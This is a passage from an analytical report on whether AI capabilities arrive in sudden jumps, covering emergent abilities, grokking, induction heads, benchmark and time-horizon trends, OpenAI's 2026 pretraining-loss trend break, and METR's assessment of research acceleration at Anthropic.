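|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
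| Benefiting from written-out steps in maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic across several powers of ten of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. On a test of truthfulness, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, while the largest scored more than 20 percent above it.

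GPT-3's developers had suggested that it failed at the Word in Context benchmark because of its design or training. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much computation. Papert had criticised Dreyfus for a similar mistake.

Abilities can appear at smaller model sizes than the table lists. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, were near chance. Better training data may be the reason. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but others soon got it to work with 11 billion.

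### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right is

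p^L

The same formula applies to any task that needs several correct steps. For 20 steps it gives these results:

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The biggest improvement per step, from 0.50 to 0.80, barely changes the last column. The much smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises full success from 12 to 82 percent.

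Schaeffer and his colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved steadily with model size.

Testing on a larger set of problems also showed that the small models' accuracy had been above zero. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30 percent of the time. It then gets the whole answer right about 0.24 percent of the time, so it has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

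Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual progress. A model usually gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise, so that probability can rise steadily for a long time without improving the score. LaMDA's sudden gains on such tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities themselves. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either multiple-choice grading or a rule that the answer must match exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose by training networks to reconstruct photographs. Larger networks did steadily better, but the results showed a jump when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error fell below a cut-off.

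Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the scoring was at best part of the answer, partly because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than chance. The two groups disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests, since Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models can't have them.

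### When only full success is useful

A bank transfer with only 19 of 20 digits right is useless, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For people who need these tasks done, full success is the right measure and the jump is real. By contrast, a translator who can fix one clumsy sentence benefits from partial success. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on what people want.

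A jump in usefulness can still be predictable. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 40 percent of steps and its developers halve that rate every year. Over four years, its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 0.004 percent to 1.2, 12, 36 and then 60 percent. If the first year's gain is extended in a straight line, AI Impacts' formula counts the second year's gain as a jump of 8.6 years. But anyone who tracks mistakes per step will see a steady halving and can estimate roughly when the model will become useful.

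Mistakes in real tasks aren't independent, so the formula doesn't fit them exactly. A model that completes nine out of ten tasks flawlessly and fails every step of the tenth has a per-step accuracy of 0.90, but it succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, not the 12 percent the formula gives for 20-step tasks. Models can also correct their own mistakes. If a model gets 10 percent of steps wrong but catches and fixes half of those mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 0.95, and its success rate on a 20-step task roughly triples, to 36 percent. A modest gain in self-checking can therefore make a large practical difference.

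Sometimes the jump comes from a new way of using a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. A chart of scores against model size wouldn't have predicted this improvement, however smooth the score.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

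Some sudden changes still appear when performance is measured continuously. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Because the last two measures are continuous, this contradicts the simplest version of the mirage argument. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment.

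*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys research on the inner workings of networks and concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of sudden change, but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism. To find out, researchers have had to look inside much smaller networks.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, to do arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network saw half of all possible division problems. Within 1,000 training steps it could answer nearly all of these, but it had only memorised them. It did very poorly on the other half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to master them. The researchers named this late, sudden generalisation "grokking".

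Early on, the network's score on new division problems was as flat as its score on a task it couldn't learn. Someone who watched only the first 50,000 steps might have concluded that it would never learn division. That conclusion would have been right for some other operations, at least within the number of steps the researchers allowed. The network never learned x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95 percent of the problems. Dreyfus had faced the same difficulty in telling slow progress from a dead end.

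In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found what was happening during such a plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs, and then worked out the method it had learned. The model turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the answer from where they ended. It did this at five different frequencies, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers removed them.

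They could then measure how much the network had relied on those five frequencies at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, while its performance on new sums hardly changed. In the next few thousand passes, it discarded the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. Weight decay drove this process. It is a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, which favours the rotation method because that method needs smaller weights.

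The jump in accuracy was real, but the change inside the network was mostly gradual. Still, Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and they had no way to calculate in advance when the jump would come.

Grokking in this extreme form may also be rare outside such experiments. The long delay disappeared when Nanda and his colleagues gave their network enough data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual training setup.

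### Induction heads

A more important sudden change happens in ordinary language models and involves induction heads. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, which token came just before it.

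*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how well a model learns from the text in its context by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Loss is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring can't have produced this jump.

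On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" again.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong in small models. Single-layer networks can't normally form induction heads and don't show the jump, but they improved too when the researchers changed their design so that they could. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form at about the same time as the improvement, and the researchers sometimes could compare the two at only 15 points during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed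 the link in a simplified model where 19 quantities described everything the network could learn. Three of them were enough to form an induction head, and the loss fell as it formed.

### Variation between training runs

Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. But two runs with the same design and data can turn out differently, since each begins with random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points on sums with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score.

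This can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a model learns the skill is 30 percent at one size and 40, 60 and 70 percent at the next three. The average improves steadily, but the most common result switches from failure to success between the second size and the third. A researcher with only one model of each size could easily see a jump there, or somewhere else by chance.

Zhao and his colleagues therefore disagree with both sides. Each model either learns the skill or doesn't, and scoring it differently can't make that difference gradual, but a model's size often affects only its chance of learning the skill. They did find an abrupt threshold in each set of experiments. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded in one set, and no model with fewer than two attention heads per layer succeeded in the other.

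They got a similar split with a real language model, Qwen2.5, at half a billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with 10 percent exam questions from MMLU. Some of the retrained copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. A version of the model three times as large learned the format every time. Much of the apparent jump in knowledge was a jump in following the format, which illustrates Mitchell's warning about benchmarks with impressive names.

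Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden changes in Pythia, a family of language models, using ten training runs at each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model.

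The researchers then took the copy from just before the leap and replaced the patterns in up to 16 of its attention heads with those from just after the leap, which enabled it to do the task. It already had most of what it needed, and a few missing patterns had held it back. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky believes happened in human evolution, although repeating a sequence is a much narrower skill than metallurgy.

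### Attempts to predict emergence

If abilities depend on pretraining loss, developers can use the loss to estimate when a known ability will appear in a new model. But someone first has to find the loss the ability requires, so this helps little with an ability no model has shown.

The order in which skills appear may be easier to predict. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of models and found that they learned skills in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81. Models usually learned tasks that combine several skills after learning the skills themselves. The researchers could also use a model's inner workings to predict fairly well how it would progress on simple combined tasks they hadn't yet tested.

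Small models can also help developers choose training data for large ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that trained models on 25 collections of text. With continuous scores, models that used 0.01 percent of the final computing made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable. This method doesn't predict when a new skill will appear.

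*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests whether the arrival of a skill can be predicted. It compares most earlier warning signs to "weather lore", because nobody had used them to predict when a skill would arrive and then scored the prediction. Its method gives a range of dates for the skill's arrival in each training run, and the final test is blind. The paper also includes runs in which the researchers made the skill impossible to learn, by removing the necessary data or altering the network. Without these runs, a method that always predicts a jump would look better than it is.

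Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was too early to tell whether new methods would make emergence more predictable, and that researchers disagreed about how unpredictable it was. The newer work makes prediction look more feasible, at least for skills that researchers have already defined and can test repeatedly.

### From small models to a whole field

These experiments show that gradual training can suddenly change what a network does. Researchers can also find the cause by repeating a run and changing one thing at a time, which they cannot do with the history of AI or the evolution of apes.

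But these experiments plot ability against model size or training steps, while progress in the field is measured in years. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, an ability that goes from useless to good while computing grows tenfold takes about 17 months to improve. The rise looks abrupt on a chart of model sizes, but developers could test several models of intermediate size in that time. If they release only the first and last, users see a sudden improvement.

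A large model also learns many skills. Schaeffer and his colleagues mention a hypothesis that language consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, which a network learns one by one. Even if it learns each piece abruptly, its average ability can rise smoothly. The whole model would jump only if it learned many skills at once, or learned one that was useful for many others.

Induction heads come closest to the second case, because they help a model learn from context, which is useful for almost everything a language model does. They form about 1 or 2 percent of the way through a large model's training, so users never use a version without them. The experiments can't show whether the best models still lack another skill this general.

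A list of tasks that today's models can't do wouldn't settle that either. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance, many requiring abstract reasoning, such as chess and difficult mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. By 2026, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, as well as greater size, made this possible, and an experiment that changes only the size of a network can't predict what new methods will add.

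## Trends in benchmarks and training loss

A network can learn one skill abruptly, but the dispute about AI progress concerns the whole field over many years. The longest records of that progress are combined benchmark scores, the length of tasks that models can finish, and pretraining loss. Progress on all three has sped up since 2023, though at different times. The most recent speed-up, in pretraining loss, is barely visible in the other two measures.

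### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because it starts out too hard for every model and a year or two later is too easy for the best ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who took different tests. It predicts each score as

score = σ(a · (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

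Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

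The table shows what the formula predicts for two invented benchmarks, with a set at 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score if difficulty is 130 | Score if difficulty is 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |

Progress appears to slow down on the easier benchmark and speed up on the harder one, but the two steps are equal on the combined scale. They are equal only because the formula assumes an S-curve of this shape, so ECI doesn't meet Lewis's demand for a scale on which every unit means the same amount of "better". ECI is still much less likely to mislead than any single test.

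### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon has more natural units. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a collection of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For many of them, METR timed people who completed the task and took an average. For the rest, a researcher estimated the time. Each model typically tries each task eight times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for that model:

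chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, it is only about 1.2 hours.

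The uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the collection. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but only about seven hours when METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up. Better performance can even lower the measured horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, because its few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

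The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

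### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using both series and two others: an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and a series from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each series. The first was a straight line. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The third was a line that could bend once, at the point that best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a curve that speeds up very slightly to a hyperbola.

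A more flexible curve usually fits past data better whether or not it is right, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its error over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent model releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

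Progress clearly sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Two lines, with a separate one for reasoning models, fit best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the older line predicted and then improved about two to three times as fast. This combined a jump with a trend break, as AI Impacts found in most of the older technologies whose pace changed sharply.

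The evidence is stronger for the trend break than for the jump. Several of the continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and those curves show progress speeding up without a jump. Any jump was also small by AI Impacts' standard. The best ECI score has lately risen by 16.6 points a year, roughly double the earlier rate. To meet the standard, a jump would have to equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate, which is more than 80 points, or four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

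A single line fitted the WeirdML data best, indicating no acceleration. The benchmark gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. However, the data begin only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these two fields, where computers can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, but nobody has a comparably long series of measurements for, say, the quality of legal advice.

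The break also looks different for each company. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the change in the best ECI score in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and held the record for a while. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show a similar doubling in late 2025, whose cause people dispute. nostalgebraist notes that each company sped up once and the latest to do so took the lead, so the record as a whole did not speed up twice and reach four times its original pace.

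### Whether the time horizon has jumped

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which raises the yearly increase from 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Understanding AI lists horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months.

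Opus 4.6 impressed people because its time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.5 months, so this doubling came a month and a half early, a gap far smaller than METR's margin of error.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. The horizon passed eight hours half a year later by continuing along the faster trend.

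His conclusion fits Epoch AI's well, but it leaves open how long the faster pace will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the speed-up may come from companies quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning to match pretraining. They can only catch up once, so this would move the old trend forward by less than a year. Counting from o1, the old trend would have reached a time horizon of two hours and 40 minutes by February 2026. Opus 4.6's 12 hours put it about 15 months ahead, which counts against a short catch-up. It doesn't exclude one, because if the true figure was six hours, the lead was only eight months.

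Each doubling of a time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30, and rose steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

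The leading models went through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the horizon probably exaggerates their progress in those years. The easy stretch doesn't explain the later pace, because o1's horizon was already past 30 minutes. If anything, Fithian's correction makes progress in 2025 look more impressive compared with earlier years.

### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the most direct challenge to the exponential forecasts in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that it had already passed its inflection point, where growth is fastest. Using a second model that treats basic abilities and reasoning separately, they estimated an inflection point in the near future. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of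 their own.

Any such fit is problematic because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it is a good part of the way to its ceiling. The table compares a standard S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start, both as a percentage of the S-curve's ceiling.

| S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 100% |

At the inflection point, the exponential is only twice as high as the S-curve, which is within the usual uncertainty in a measured horizon. One or two models near the end of the series can therefore determine which curve fits better. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate statistical model, finding that four reasonable curves fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

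Later results don't fit the predicted plateau. After the S-curve's inflection point, each month should add less to the horizon than the month before, but Opus 4.6 added about six hours to GPT-5.2's record in two months. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was a little over an hour, and by April another model had reached three hours. Growth will have to level off at some point, but it hadn't done so when the S-curve predicted.

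METR's own measurements may soon level off for a different reason. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so they can't show much difference between a model with a 50-hour horizon and one with a 500-hour horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". They supplement the time horizon with a combined index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

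### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on narrow tests can rise much faster than scores on the combined scales. Epoch AI commissioned research-level math problems for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

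A score can do this while ability rises steadily. Suppose all the problems were equally hard and ability grew by the same amount every month, at the rate needed to raise the score from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months. ECI's formula then gives 26 percent after four months, 59 percent after seven and 86 percent after ten. The score rises fastest in the middle, while ability passes through the small range that the test can detect.

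The best models took little more than a year to cross a range of scores on Tier 4 that Epoch AI had designed to be out of reach. That rise is too fast to dismiss, but it doesn't establish a jump or a trend break, because either would require an earlier trend and Tier 4 had none when it launched. Epoch AI's mathematics index is better suited to the question because it includes the easier tiers and several older competitions. Its data favour a trend break around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

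### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, because competitors could use it to judge their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits tied to pretraining loss. He thinks most of what AI can do comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of the result.

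OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

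A small fall in loss can accompany a large improvement in performance. In the earlier example of a solution with ten decisive words, the chance of getting all ten right rose from almost nothing to 35 percent while the loss fell by only 0.022. A fall of that size took a year on the old trend and takes less than two months on the new one.

By the definitions used here, this is a trend break. The two lines meet at the break, so the fit can't show a jump even if one occurred, but the total gain limits how large it could have been. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would take 5.3 years at the old rate, so the lead is about 4.6 years. Even if the whole gain had arrived in one step, it would have been less than half the size of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts.

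The data refute a common belief that pretraining had stopped producing gains, as Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), but they don't rule out diminishing returns. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether each unit of compute now produces more improvement or the company is using much more compute.

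Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that earlier in the series the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. The exception to the flat loss was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the fall in loss after February 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had reached with GPT-4.5.

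### Rival explanations for the break

The graph may be misleading because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a program has a total loss of 1,000. Splitting it into 2,000 tokens gives an average loss of 0.50, while splitting it into 1,800 longer tokens gives 0.56, even though the model predicts the program equally well. That difference equals about two and a half years of the old trend. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models improved more before 2026 than the graph shows, and the ratio of seven is too high. But the change came in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall in 2026.

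The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape may be an artefact, partly because the test text is code and companies now train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. The choice of text made little difference to how loss related to ability. This is reassuring, but Ivanov did not test the OpenAI models in question, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

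A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used computing capacity that earlier models had left idle. gw doesn't claim certainty but considers this the default explanation unless there is a better one.

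Scaling laws make it plausible. When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of that factor. If OpenAI's base models had already been getting the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the industry, a fall 7.1 times as fast would require growth of 10^7.1, or about 13 million-fold a year. That is impossible. If they had been getting only 1.4-fold, the required growth is

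1.4^7.1 ≈ 11

which is about the industry's ordinary pace. The figure of 1.4 is an assumption chosen to show the effect. But it means that a company which had stalled could produce a break this large merely by returning to normal.

A third explanation is that AI systems now speed up the research behind pretraining. Pachocki thinks they could conceivably bring a rapid succession of such advances as early as 2027. The second and third explanations can both be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. Loss should fall more slowly again once a backlog runs out, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. Nine months of data is too little to distinguish between the two explanations.

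Anthropic's data favour the catch-up explanation. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports METR's assessment that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, in part because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different texts, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Still, a sevenfold trend break at OpenAI and at most a weak one at Anthropic, its closest rival, look more like a recovery at OpenAI than a change in the whole field.

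### Why ECI shows no break in 2026

If predicting text is the core of intelligence, the best models should have started to improve much faster in February 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds no such acceleration in either ECI or MCI.

By Ivanov's figures, the best downloadable reasoning models have gained 13.3 ECI points a year. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones still gained 6.9 points a year, presumably through better post-training, which leaves about 6.4 points that came with lower loss. Multiplying only that part by seven would give about 45 points and raise the total to nearly 52 points a year, almost four times the old pace and too large a change to miss.

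OpenAI's models probably depended much less on pretraining. Suppose falling loss contributed only 1 of the 16 points they gained each year before 2026. A sevenfold increase in that contribution would add 6 points a year, or 4.5 in nine months, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between one model and the next.

METR offered another explanation on 5 December in a note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens to reason at greater length. Getting better at this can raise a model's benchmark scores even if its loss barely changes, and both ECI and MCI let models write at length. According to Techkoll's account of the argument, OpenAI's models have improved through lower loss and better use of output tokens in different proportions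 over time.

The first half of this is well supported. Pretraining ends before reinforcement learning begins, so pretraining loss can't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan considers this a serious drawback of using loss to set limits, and reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores with almost no change in loss. This explains why OpenAI's benchmark scores climbed in years when its loss was flat.

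This explanation fits 2026 less well. If pretraining suddenly contributed much more while the total kept rising at the same rate, gains from longer reasoning must have shrunk at about the same time. That could have happened, perhaps because OpenAI moved people and computing from reasoning to pretraining, but it would be a coincidence if the two changes canceled out. Researchers could check by scoring all 13 models with the same strict limit on how much they can write. If METR is right, those scores should rise slowly until early 2026 and then faster, in line with the improvement in loss.

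## Evidence from inside AI companies on faster research

Cotra and Denain measured that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. One possible reason is that AI systems now speed up the research. Published scores can't show whether this is happening, because that requires information about unreleased models and about how a company's researchers work. Anthropic let METR examine both in the autumn of 2026.

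### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what they reviewed, including about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its AI models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR got more access than it expected, but it worked only from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

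In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

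Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### The estimate of a twofold acceleration

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect a change in pace, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

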